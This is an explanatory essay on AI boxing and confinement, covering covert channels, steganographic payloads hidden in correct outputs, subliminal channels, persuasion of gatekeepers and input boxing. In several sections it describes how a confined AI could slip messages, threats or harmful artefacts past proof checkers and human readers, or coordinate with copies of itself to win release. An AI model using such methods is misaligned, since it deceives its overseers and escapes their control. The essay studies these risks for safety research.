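# Hidden payloads in a boxed AI's output, and whether unread output is harmless

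## The box, its output channel and the claim about unread output

AI boxing is the practice of running an artificial intelligence on an isolated computer, with only the outside links its operators choose to allow. Some writers prefer "containment" or "confinement". Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use the three words interchangeably. Writers mostly discuss boxing for AI systems that might become far more capable than people while having aims their makers never intended. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system is safe, so one proposal is to give it very little contact with the world while people test or question it. Babcock and colleagues see boxing as a tool for that testing stage and do not expect it to work as a long-term solution.

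Most proposals leave an opening in the box, because it would be hard to get anything out of a sealed one. The output channel is the permitted route by which the AI's answers leave the box, such as a text terminal. A boxed AI that is only allowed to answer questions is called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on ways of controlling oracles, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

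One danger is that the box breaks. Babcock and colleagues looked at the major software products for isolating programs and found that every one had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the box holds and point out that the AI still affects the world through its answers. In their model the oracle picks one output from a list, and they assume that at least one item on the list would eventually lead to its release. An oracle that values release above everything else picks that item. They grant that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, but they deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that such an item exists because they want a design that would be safe even in the worst case.

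A boxed AI's answer could be correct and useful and still do damage, because it could also contain a payload. A payload is content in an output that serves an end of the AI's and that the operators did not ask for and have not noticed. To have any effect, it must act on a receiver, which can be a person, a program or another AI. (Engineers use "receiver" more narrowly. In Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, the receiver is the apparatus that decodes a signal, and the destination is "the person (or thing) for whom the message is intended".) Could a boxed AI hide a payload in its output, and would it matter if nobody read the output? Computer security researchers faced a version of the first question long before any AI was capable enough to need boxing.

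### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who wants to use a program (the service) that belongs to someone else (the owner). The service needs the customer's data to do its job, and the customer wants none of that data, some of which is confidential, to get back to the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use the term "borrowed program", which fits because the customer can run the program but cannot vouch for it. A service that does its work badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence, but Lampson points out that a leak generally leaves no sign.

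The list of possible leaks begins with the crude ones. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or send it in a message to a program the owner is running. Or it can create a temporary file, as programs ordinarily do, and give the owner access to it. An owner who checks often enough can copy the contents before the service finishes and the file disappears.

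The bill is a subtler route because the owner has to receive a copy, so the customer cannot simply block it, and the service can encode the customer's data in it. Restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but in Lampson's view, eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. By Shannon's measure, a choice among N equally likely messages carries log2 N bits, so a bill that may contain only a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024 can carry at most log2 1,024 = 10 bits. This is the first example in the confinement literature of a hidden payload in a legitimate output, although this payload serves the owner. The customer cannot tell that the amount billed also carries a message to the owner.

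Two further examples, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, involve no message in the ordinary sense. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading, so the file can carry a one-bit signal. The service needs only permission to read the file, and the owner must be allowed to write to it. If the service has the file open, the owner's attempt to open it for writing fails, which the owner records as a 1. If the attempt succeeds, the owner records a 0. The service can send a stream of data by using two more files as clocks, which each side uses to show that it has sent or received a bit.

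In Fraser's other example, a service sends data by varying its paging rate. A computer short of main memory moves blocks of data, called pages, to and from disk, and heavy paging by one program slows down the others. A program that the owner is running on the same machine can detect these changes in speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will still get the data through reliably as long as the effect on the system is not zero.

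Lampson sorts all these routes into three classes. Storage channels are places where the service can write and another program can read, immediately or later, such as the files and the file lock. Legitimate channels are the ones the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the paging rate, are "not intended for information transfer at all". Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now count storage channels as covert too, and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". The older, narrower sense of "covert" is more convenient for boxed AI because it separates the output channel from things like radio emission and power use.

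Under the rule of total isolation, a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson holds that this is enough to prevent leaks if the program also keeps no memory from one run to the next, but he calls it "quite impractical". Programs depend on the supervisor, the part of the system that manages files, memory and processor time, and the file lock and the paging rate show that even innocent-looking use of it can leak information. A looser rule lets the confined program call other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The supervisor must then be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubts that there is any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

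The proposed principle for the legitimate and covert channels is masking, which means that the customer, not the service, determines everything that goes into them. Customers would therefore write their own bills, though the service could turn the job down. Firms already buy from each other in this way. The vendor publishes its terms, and the buyer works out the sum and sends a purchase order. For covert channels, the supervisor has to enforce the mask, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk traffic until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified.

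In a 1975 reply, summarised in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner argued that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had already offered a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels. How much protection this gives depends on what could leak. Millen's example is a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel of one bit per second would leak in under nine minutes.

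### When the confined program is an intelligent agent

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, extended the problem to AI and named it the AI confinement problem. The task is to keep an AI in an environment where it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from the people in charge. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel and a processor's cooling fan as an example of a covert one, since an AI that controlled the fan could use it to send Morse code. Yampolskiy considers secure confinement unlikely to last and thinks it can at most give researchers a little more time.

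The definition stays close to Lampson's, with the AI in place of the service and the operators in place of the customer, but it leaves out the owner. A boxed AI may have no accomplice outside waiting for its data, in which case the most likely receiver is the operator who reads the answer. Lampson's customer could study the bill without harm, but an oracle's answer may be meant to influence the operator who studies it. The concern therefore shifts from leaked data to influence on the reader.

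Vinge (1993) made this argument early, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, one hour for the masters is more than a century for the prisoner.) Vinge argues that over the years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This was a reply to the technologist Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. The story is suggestive but not decisive, because Vinge assumes that enough thinking time will turn a limited channel into a way out. A prisoner who could say only yes or no might think for a thousand years without finding one.

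An intelligent agent also weakens Lampson's remedies. Masking works for the bill because the customer can calculate what it should be, but operators consult an oracle mostly for answers they can't work out themselves. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it, as with a mathematical proof, but the AI can still send a signal by choosing among several correct answers. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) finds that masking is also unavailable in Lampson's own setting if the customer can tell only that a bill is roughly plausible. The only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the capacity of the channel times the number of messages.

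That limit may not reduce the harm much. A program that reasons about its situation can choose the most damaging item in the customer's data and use the whole channel to leak it, while an ordinary program has no reason to leak that item rather than some arbitrary fragment. Schroeder de Witt's example is a credit score. American scores usually run from 300 to 850, and encoding one of those 551 values takes a little over nine bits, so a score would fit in the ten-bit bill. A damaging yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis, needs only one bit.

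Schroeder de Witt concludes that a cap on capacity limits the harm only if the sender is not strategic, if the sender and receiver lack the common knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact without discussing it, or if the cap is below the information content of the most damaging fact available. The argument is conceptual and assumes a receiver who is reasoning along with the sender. It therefore does not show that a few bits are enough to manipulate an operator who merely reads an answer. The result matters more when the receiver is another program or another AI.

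### Unread output and unused output

If a payload cannot work without a receiver, the simplest defence is to have no receiver. This leads to the claim that output nobody inspects gives the AI no influence and the operators no benefit, in both cases because nothing in the output reaches anyone.

Others have made points similar to the second half of the claim. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that if everything about the real world is classified information, a completely contained machine cannot help with any real-world problem. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an encyclopedia-style entry, says the central difficulty of boxing is to describe a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still tells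 them something important enough to matter. The claim about uninspected output implies that closing the channel does not solve this difficulty, because the operators would lose exactly as much as the AI.

But "nobody inspects" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a supermarket has a boxed program that writes the next day's order to a wholesaler. No person at either firm reads the order, but a computer at the wholesaler's picks up the file at midnight and a lorry delivers the milk in the morning. The order is unread output, which is output that no person looks at, though a machine may still use it. If a clerk instead deletes the file before midnight without opening it, the order is unused output, which is output whose content affects no person or machine outside the box.

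Both halves of the claim are false for the midnight order. The supermarket gets the benefit it wanted, its milk, and the figures the program chose send out a lorry. The program could also ask for forty-one crates, a difference nobody would query, and any software with sight of the order could take the odd number as a signal, as in Lampson's example of the bill but with a machine as the receiver.

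If the order is deleted, no milk comes, and a signal hidden in the figures reaches nobody. The second half of the claim is then close to a truism, at least if the operators wanted the AI for its answers. The first half still needs an argument that the box can affect the world only through the content of its output. If the output is unread but not deleted, both halves depend on which machines are connected to the channel and what they do with it.

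## The view that a sealed box is safe and pointless

David Chalmers, the philosopher who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", was writing in 2010 about how people could test a new AI before trusting it. Chalmers proposed starting AI systems off in virtual worlds, which are simulated environments running inside a computer. An AI could do as it liked there without acting directly on our world, and its makers could watch how it behaved in many different simulations before giving it more access. In the ideal case, which Chalmers named the leakproof singularity, the laws of the simulated world would allow no action that let anything out. ("Singularity" here means a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level.)

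### Leaks out and leaks in

A perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because a system must affect people in some way to be useful or interesting to them. At a minimum they have to observe it, which lets information out of the virtual world and affects whoever is watching. Better engineering can't close this leak without also preventing observation.

People control whether a boxed AI gets out. The makers of a virtual world will presumably keep some way to connect its inhabitants to the internet or to machinery, and many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on using that connection. An AI that wants to leave only has to give them a reason to let it out, such as the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. Chalmers thinks that a system as far beyond the smartest humans as they are beyond a mouse could work out from human psychology exactly which messages would get it released.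 It might not need a conversation. If it had read human texts, it could model its observers and behave inside the simulation in whatever way would lead them to release it.

Chalmers therefore adds that information must not leak in either. The makers should not talk to the AI or give it information about themselves. Some information will get in anyway, because people designed the virtual world and an intelligent inhabitant could draw conclusions from the design. Chalmers advises the makers to minimize quirks and any hint that the world has a designer, but still expects a very advanced AI to find clues they missed. It might even make plans based on the mere possibility that it has makers.

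This kind of test is especially vulnerable to manipulation. The makers watch the AI mainly to decide whether to release it, so an AI with bad aims has good reason to behave well whenever it suspects it is being watched.

Other writers have taken the remark about pointlessness further than Chalmers did. *On Controllability of AI* cites it to support a supposed consensus that nobody can maintain confinement. Chalmers agrees about the most advanced systems, but recommends virtual worlds for earlier ones because he thinks they are almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body in our world. The makers could expect to observe the AI for at least an initial period without giving it control over anything outside.

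Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators, also qualifies the claim that a sealed box is pointless. Jesse Prinz had suggested that we are probably living in a simulation, and that its creators would be likely to destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might leave millions of them running, "overnight, as it were", and gather statistics at the end, and they might well find ways to keep such runs from endangering them. A run that nobody watches can therefore still be useful, but it isn't completely sealed, because the statistics come out. If they amount to a single whole number from 1 to 1,000, they can carry at most about ten bits, far less than an observer would get from watching the run.

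### "Safe, but useless"

Yudkowsky and Soares put the same view more bluntly in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it isn't hard to stop an AI from affecting the world, since its developers could seal the computers under a thick layer of concrete and keep everybody away. They call an AI like that "safe, but useless", because it can't do the things its developers want it for, such as curing cancer or inventing things.

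Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, whose job is to turn what it tells her into miraculous new technology. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand. They conclude that Alice has become the AI's arms and legs. They distinguish this from the more familiar worry that a clever AI could talk a suspicious gatekeeper into releasing it, which Yudkowsky once tried out in a role-play for a $20 bet. Even if Alice is incorruptible and never opens the box, what she builds could still do harm. They also don't expect anyone to be able to check it first, and compare the task to inspecting a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick the inspectors.

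This argument is convincing when Alice has to take the plan on trust, as in the story, but weaker when she can follow it. If she asks for a shorter delivery route and checks it on a map, she is acting on the AI's advice, but she knows where each turn leads. The AI could perhaps still hide a signal in its choice between two equally short routes, but that is a different danger from the one in the story. So the story shows that people give up safety when they use an AI for things they can't understand, but not that they do so whenever they use one.

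Participants in a 2013 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, had reached much the same dilemma. The thread begins with the question of whether a superintelligent AI could do harm from a computer with no screen, network connection or other conventional output. Some participants suggest physical tricks it might use, but others doubt that the question is worth asking. One asks why anyone would create an AI if they can't see what it is doing, and adds that if they can see, they are just as vulnerable as someone chatting with it. Another says that an AI in a lead box at the bottom of the ocean would presumably stay contained, but that its makers might as well not build it. Someone else replies that containing a strong AI probably isn't very difficult, and that the hard problem is to contain it "while getting anything useful out of it".

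One defence of the exercise is that if the most extreme box fails, every weaker one will too. But a programmer in the thread objects that a real project would never start with a finished AI ready to seal. Programs don't work the first time, so people would have to interact with a partly working AI for a long time to test and debug it. If it was already dangerous two weeks before completion, sealing the finished version would be too late.

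### What follows if the output has no influence

The first part of this view, that output without influence can neither help nor harm anyone, has a short proof. Let O be the output and W the state of the world outside the box afterwards. Let h(w) be the amount of harm in a state w, and b(w) the amount of benefit. Write p(w; o) for the probability that the world ends up in state w if the output is o. The expected harm and expected benefit of an output o are then:

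H(o) = Σ p(w; o) h(w)

B(o) = Σ p(w; o) b(w)

If the state of the world w is independent of the output o, then p(w; o) is the same for every o, and we can write it as p(w). The expected harm is then Σ p(w) h(w) and the expected benefit is Σ p(w) b(w), where both sums run over all possible states w. Neither expression contains o, so the output's content changes neither the expected harm nor the expected benefit.

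This proves the claim for unused output, such as the supermarket order that a clerk deletes without opening. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence or aims, so a cleverer AI could not get around it by choosing a better output. It applies equally to harm and benefit because it treats both as quantities that depend on the state of the world.

"Independent" has to mean that changing the output would not change the probabilities of events in the world. Statistical independence is the wrong test, because output can be correlated with events it doesn't affect. For example, a sealed box that holds last week's weather records might print "rain tomorrow" mostly before wet days, but its unread forecasts would have no effect on the weather.

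The proof shows only that harm and benefit don't vary with the output. They needn't be zero, since the box still costs money and uses electricity. The proof also covers only influence through the content of the output, so heat or radio emission would need a separate argument. And W includes only the world outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover harm inside it. Chalmers remarks that switching off a simulation would be a form of genocide if the AIs in it are conscious.

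*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* instead makes a sealed box useless by definition, because it counts any answer that helps with a real-world problem as a leak. But a leak in this sense need not hurt anybody, so the definition doesn't settle whether a machine that helps is dangerous.

### What the stronger claim needs

Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger claim that once people let an AI affect the world in order to use it, "you lose the safety in the process". The proof doesn't support this. It proves that harm and benefit both stay fixed when the output has no influence, but not that serious harm becomes possible once the output has influence and the benefit starts to vary.

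Suppose a laboratory has two drugs that have both passed safety trials, and enough money to test only one of them for effectiveness this year. It asks a boxed AI which is more likely to work. The AI can answer only by lighting a lamp or leaving it dark, and the laboratory looks at the lamp once. A good tip could save a year. The worst the AI can do is to pick the weaker drug, which costs the laboratory a year that it might have lost anyway by tossing a coin. The channel is useful, and the operators know before they switch it on how much they could lose. (The example depends on people having run the safety trials without the AI's help. If the AI had designed both drugs, the laboratory would be in Alice's position.)

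The argument needs three more premises to get from influence to a loss of safety. At least one output available to the AI must be seriously harmful, the AI must be able to find it, and the AI must want to send it. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a more cautious conclusion, that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety. That conclusion requires only that all three premises might be true together, while the claim that people lose their safety requires them to be true, or at least likely.

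Yudkowsky and Soares accept the premise that a harmful output is available for every channel through which an AI can affect the world. Chalmers accepts it for a very advanced AI, even if people only watch. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it too, but only to design for the worst case. The premise is very plausible for a channel that carries long instructions for building things nobody understands, since it would be surprising if none of the things such instructions could describe were dangerous. It is much less plausible for the lamp, and researchers who want to limit an oracle's output to a bare answer hope to make the premise false for the channels they allow.

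Participants in the LessWrong thread disagree more about whether the AI can find the harmful output. One suggests freezing the AI and looking at what it is thinking. Another objects that it could have left a message there. Someone replies that nobody has told the AI to expect a reader, and that the reader is just as likely to look in the wrong place. Someone also suggests that a bored superintelligence would fill its whole source code with material designed to disturb the mind of anyone who looked. But another participant points out that it would have to write this without a clear model of a human mind, and that people would probably notice the failed attempts and destroy it.

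Shovelain and Mckernon, in *information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, turn this doubt into a proposal they call input boxing. The operators restrict what the AI knows instead of what it can send. The information it has at any time is what it started with, plus what it has taken in, minus what it has used. If the easiest escape requires more information than that, the AI can't carry it out. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence, because they already assume that it deduces everything deducible from its information.

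Shovelain and Mckernon rely partly on a 1970 theorem about control systems, one version of which is that every good key must be a model of the lock it opens. They also use a result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on the limits of control. Each bit of information a controller gathers from a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. The researcher John Wentworth offers an apparent counterexample, in which a short password unlocks a long message, so a few bits of observation bring an enormous gain. Shovelain and Mckernon reply that the password is valuable only because the AI can then read the message, and that the operators would limit that reading too.

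Even if that reply works, an AI with no relevant knowledge could produce a harmful output by chance. If one output in a thousand were harmful and the AI picked outputs at random, it would have about a 63% chance of sending at least one harmful output in a thousand answers. Input boxing therefore also requires harmful outputs to be very rare.

The greater difficulty is that useful work requires information. One participant in the thread imagines an AI that only turns English descriptions into working software, with no parts that would motivate it to do anything else, but concedes that many people think good software design requires knowledge of human psychology and of the businesses that will use the program. Another participant suggests that even a chess program could build a model of its human opponents from their moves, then use its own moves to offer help to anyone who would let it win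 more often. This is far-fetched, but it shows that a narrow task doesn't guarantee ignorance of the outside world. Shovelain and Mckernon hope that operators could withhold only the hazardous information, though they admit that this would give up the guarantee. It is late to start withholding information from today's language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers thought such writing would let an AI model its observers.

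The remaining premise is that the AI wants to send the harmful output. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for an AI whose aims differ from ours, and they expect such aims by default. They also say that people might one day build a smarter-than-human AI that wants good outcomes, so even on their view a useful AI doesn't have to be dangerous. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, considers the underlying case still open. Boxing itself might make the premise more likely to be true. One objection in *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about an earlier talk by Chalmers, is that an intelligence that develops in a sealed world will probably see people as its jailers and is unlikely to be friendly towards them.

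Others reject the premise for particular kinds of AI. People often argue that an AI set to factor a large number would want a faster processor. A participant in the LessWrong thread answers that it would not, because nothing in its goal refers to time in the real world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a design meant to give an AI no reason to seek power outside its box, and the box in this case contains the operator as well. The operator sits in a glass chamber. Around it are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, a risk that the paper puts well below those of a coal miner or an astronaut. The AI receives its rewards from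 the operator inside the room, so the walls are there to keep outside events from affecting them. The operator reads the screen throughout, which makes this box neither sealed in Chalmers's sense nor useless. (Other designs switch an oracle off before anyone sees its answer, also to remove the motive.)

Operators who boxed an AI because they didn't know what it wanted can't simply assume that it has no wish to do harm. They need another reason to think so, such as a design that removes the motive. Likewise, if they don't know what it has learned, they can't simply assume that it is unable to find a harmful output. The stronger claim is therefore most convincing when a very capable AI has unknown aims and knows people well, and its operators carry out plans they don't understand. The argument doesn't support extending the claim to every useful channel.

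### What developers do instead

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies won't keep their systems in boxes. They now find the old debate about boxes rather quaint, because companies are making every effort to connect their AIs to the internet. Companies train them on networked computers and let them run code, and an AI that can read a customer's email is more profitable than one that can't. Yudkowsky and Soares think this already creates far too many interactions for people to monitor. If one company did keep its AI tightly constrained, they argue, a more reckless competitor would end up in control of the future.

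*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, raises the same problem of competition. Boxing seems to stall an AI without giving anyone a way to use its full capacity safely, so an unconstrained AI will overtake it as soon as somebody is less careful. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its users' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

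Recent products support what Yudkowsky and Soares say about companies' behavior. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending its personal assistants, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. A dot works across a customer's apps and takes on continuing responsibilities. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the customer bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the customer approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*, and Plus subscribers in the United States can now approve purchases inside ChatGPT. A person still has to approve these transactions, and a refund is much easier to understand than the inventions Alice has to build.

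But these are finished products, and most of the case for boxing concerns an earlier stage. Chalmers, like Babcock and colleagues, mainly wanted a place to study an AI before deciding what to do with it. Shovelain and Mckernon think input boxing could let evaluators provoke hazardous behaviour in a test without letting it escape. The box may be only temporary, although Yampolskiy has argued that people should never release a confined AI, even with reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers disagrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined, smarter-than-human AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

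## How a payload could hide in output that people read

Operators who want to use a boxed AI's answers will normally read them, which gives some protection because they can throw out an answer that is wrong or openly hostile. Reading protects them less if the AI gives them exactly what they asked for and hides a payload in details the request left open.

### Choice as a carrier

Almost every request leaves the AI some choices, and those choices can carry a message. Suppose the operators ask for a proof of a theorem and run it through a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. If the proof has ten places where two steps can come in either order, there are 2^10 = 1,024 valid versions. The AI can number them from 0 to 1,023 by writing 0 for each place where the two steps are in alphabetical order and 1 for each place where they aren't, then reading the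 ten digits as a binary number. To send the number 613, it hands over the version whose digits are 1001100101. The checker accepts this proof, as it would any of the others, and the AI's choice has carried 10 bits.

Everything in this proof is true and belongs there. Lampson's customer could dispute a bill that looked too high, but the operators have no similar grounds to object to this proof, because all 1,024 proofs are equally good and the operators never said which one they wanted.

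This choice can carry at most ten bits. If only 64 of the versions read like something a mathematician would write, an AI that wants to avoid notice can send only log2 64 = 6 bits. Longer answers usually offer more choices. A hundred two-way choices would allow up to 100 bits, and ordinary prose allows far more, because a writer could word nearly every sentence differently.

But the bits have no effect unless someone or something can decode them. An operator who doesn't know the numbering sees a proof in version 613, just as in version 612. A payload's chance of working therefore depends at least as much on who or what receives it as on the number of bits.

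### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape by letter, but the warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. They must therefore hide the plan in letters that look innocent to him. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, and *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces its scientific study to Simmons's problem.

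The warden and the second prisoner see the same letter and differ only in what they know. Anderson and Petitcolas assume that the warden knows the prisoners' method, so secrecy depends entirely on a key that the two prisoners have somehow shared. Without the key, the second prisoner learns no more from the letter than the warden does. Anderson and Petitcolas also give the historical example of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The two words meant the same thing to anyone who didn't know the code.

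*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a version in which even a complete inspection of the message finds nothing. The warden can decrypt every message and confirm that it is the one he expected, and Simmons remarks that he is technically right that nothing is hidden in it. The warden believes that the sender has one encryption key, but the sender has two, and both produce ciphers that decrypt to the same message. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the message with each and sees which result matches the cipher that arrived.

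Digital signatures offer more room. A signature is a set of extra numbers attached to a message to prove who sent it. In the two schemes that Simmons studied, a signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. A third of the bits carry the message, a third authenticate it, and the last third is left over because the signer has to pick a random number and almost any will do. A sender can use a hidden message as that number. The signature remains valid, and a receiver who knows the signer's secret key can recover the hidden message.

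*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the problem to arms control. In 1978, the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The reports would have carried signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge, and Simmons discovered that such signatures could hide a message. Since log2 1,000 is just under 10, ten hidden bits are enough to pick out one silo. Even a message that short could do harm, because the receiver already has a map of the silos.

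The engineering details are less certain. An account on ScienceBlogs (2018) describes sealed units containing a cryptographic module of Soviet design, which could have encoded extra information in the Americans' own answers. The US National Security Agency apparently thought that this worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, and the plan was dropped because of its cost. The same account reports a reader's doubt about whether Simmons remembered the treaty background correctly. Simmons published working constructions, so the mathematics doesn't depend on his memory of the treaty.

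### Correct answers from a hostile genie

The AI researcher Paul Christiano brought the problem to boxed AI in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists combined and wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The owner can also free or destroy it, so it has a reason to cooperate. An obvious plan is to ask only for things a computer can check and have the filter block everything else.

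Christiano points out what could still get through. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that nobody had then proved, might be valid and also encode "some terrible threat" that tricks the owner into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The general problem comes out in the comments under the post. The filter already takes care of incorrect answers. What remains is the danger of a correct one in which everything apart from its correctness is "optimized against you". (Christiano's remedy was to take away the genie's choice among correct answers.)

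A threat hidden in a proof works only if the person threatened understands it, so it can't be in a code that only the genie knows. But a reader can notice things that the filter, a proof checker, ignores, such as the names of the intermediate results, or lemmas. If a proof has twenty-five lemmas and the genie may name them as it likes, their initials can spell "Release me or the dam will fail". A free choice among 26 letters carries about 4.7 bits, so the sentence takes about 118 bits. The filter passes the proof because it is valid, and the owner eventually notices the initials. For the threat to work, the owner must also believe that the genie can make the dam fail from inside its bottle.

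The galaxy program is an artefact, like a drug or a machine design. Such an artefact acts when somebody runs, swallows or builds it, and it doesn't have to convince anybody of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares's Alice, who builds inventions she doesn't understand, is in danger from this kind of payload. It doesn't need a prearranged code either, because a computer executes whatever instructions it receives and a body reacts to whatever molecule it absorbs.

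A harmful artefact can work only if the operators use it. At least one design that meets their specification must also do the harmful thing, in a way that their tests miss. The AI must also predict how the artefact will behave in a world where it can't run experiments. This is hard for a new drug but much easier for a program, because an AI can usually test software on the computer it runs on.

The risk from an artefact depends on whether a dangerous design is among the acceptable ones, and the number of bits in the choice is a poor guide to that. Suppose two drug designs both shrink tumours in a one-year trial, but one destroys the liver in the fifth year. The choice between them carries only one bit, which is enough to do the harm. A free choice among a million harmless designs carries almost 20 bits and can't injure any patient.

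Simmons studied coded messages, which are in some ways the hardest payload for a boxed AI to use. The operators must pass the output on, perhaps by publishing the proof. The receiver must know to look for the message and how to read it, and must be able and willing to act on it. Simmons's prisoners could have agreed on a code before their arrest, but an AI that has been in a box since its makers first switched it on has had no chance to do so.

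The AI and its receiver don't necessarily need a shared secret. Anderson and Petitcolas show that a sender can hide a message using a key the receiver has made public, so that only the receiver's private key recovers it. The AI must still somehow have learned the public key, and somebody outside must be checking for messages. A later AI may be a more likely receiver than a human accomplice. Two copies of the same system could perhaps arrive at the same code separately, because each could work out what the other would choose.

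Some of Christiano's commenters took this idea further. Christiano's scheme used many genies in succession, and one commenter suggested that they could coordinate without any contact by predicting one another. Another proposed that each genie would supply only "infected" proofs, containing information that would eventually lead people to build an unboxed genie that served a compromise among the aims of all the others. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if it were possible, but replied that a genie that cared most about its own immediate reward would have no reason to take part. (Christiano later conceded, because of other comments, that the scheme doesn't work at all.) Nobody in the discussion showed that separate systems would find the same code. This seems plausible for exact copies, but it is a guess for systems with different designs and aims. A later training run can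 also be a receiver, and it doesn't need aims of its own to be one.

Persuasion has the fewest requirements. It doesn't need a code, because the reader already knows the language, and the operators don't have to build or publish anything. The AI needs enough room in its answer for an argument, or at least a slanted choice of facts. It also needs a reader who has the power to do something it wants and whose mind it can change. How much an AI can change a reader's mind varies, and people have tried to measure it.

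### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known attempt is a game that Yudkowsky devised in 2002 for people who said that no AI could talk them into releasing it. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the doubter played a gatekeeper with sole power to let it out. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could decide in advance to refuse everything. If the AI was still in the box at the end, Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper a small sum. The first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, stood to win $10 in March 2002, and the second, David McFadzean, stood to win $20 that July. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger stakes, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

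The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, confine the test to persuasion. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, even though a real AI could use one to escape. The person playing the AI may not offer real money. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, and can't stall by demanding a cure for cancer, because the AI player can declare that the cure has arrived and works.

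These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Another player, Tuxedage, reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* losing two games in a row after a win. Players agree to keep the conversation secret so that sceptics can't read the transcript and declare that they would have held out. As a result, nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work on an operator with a real AI.

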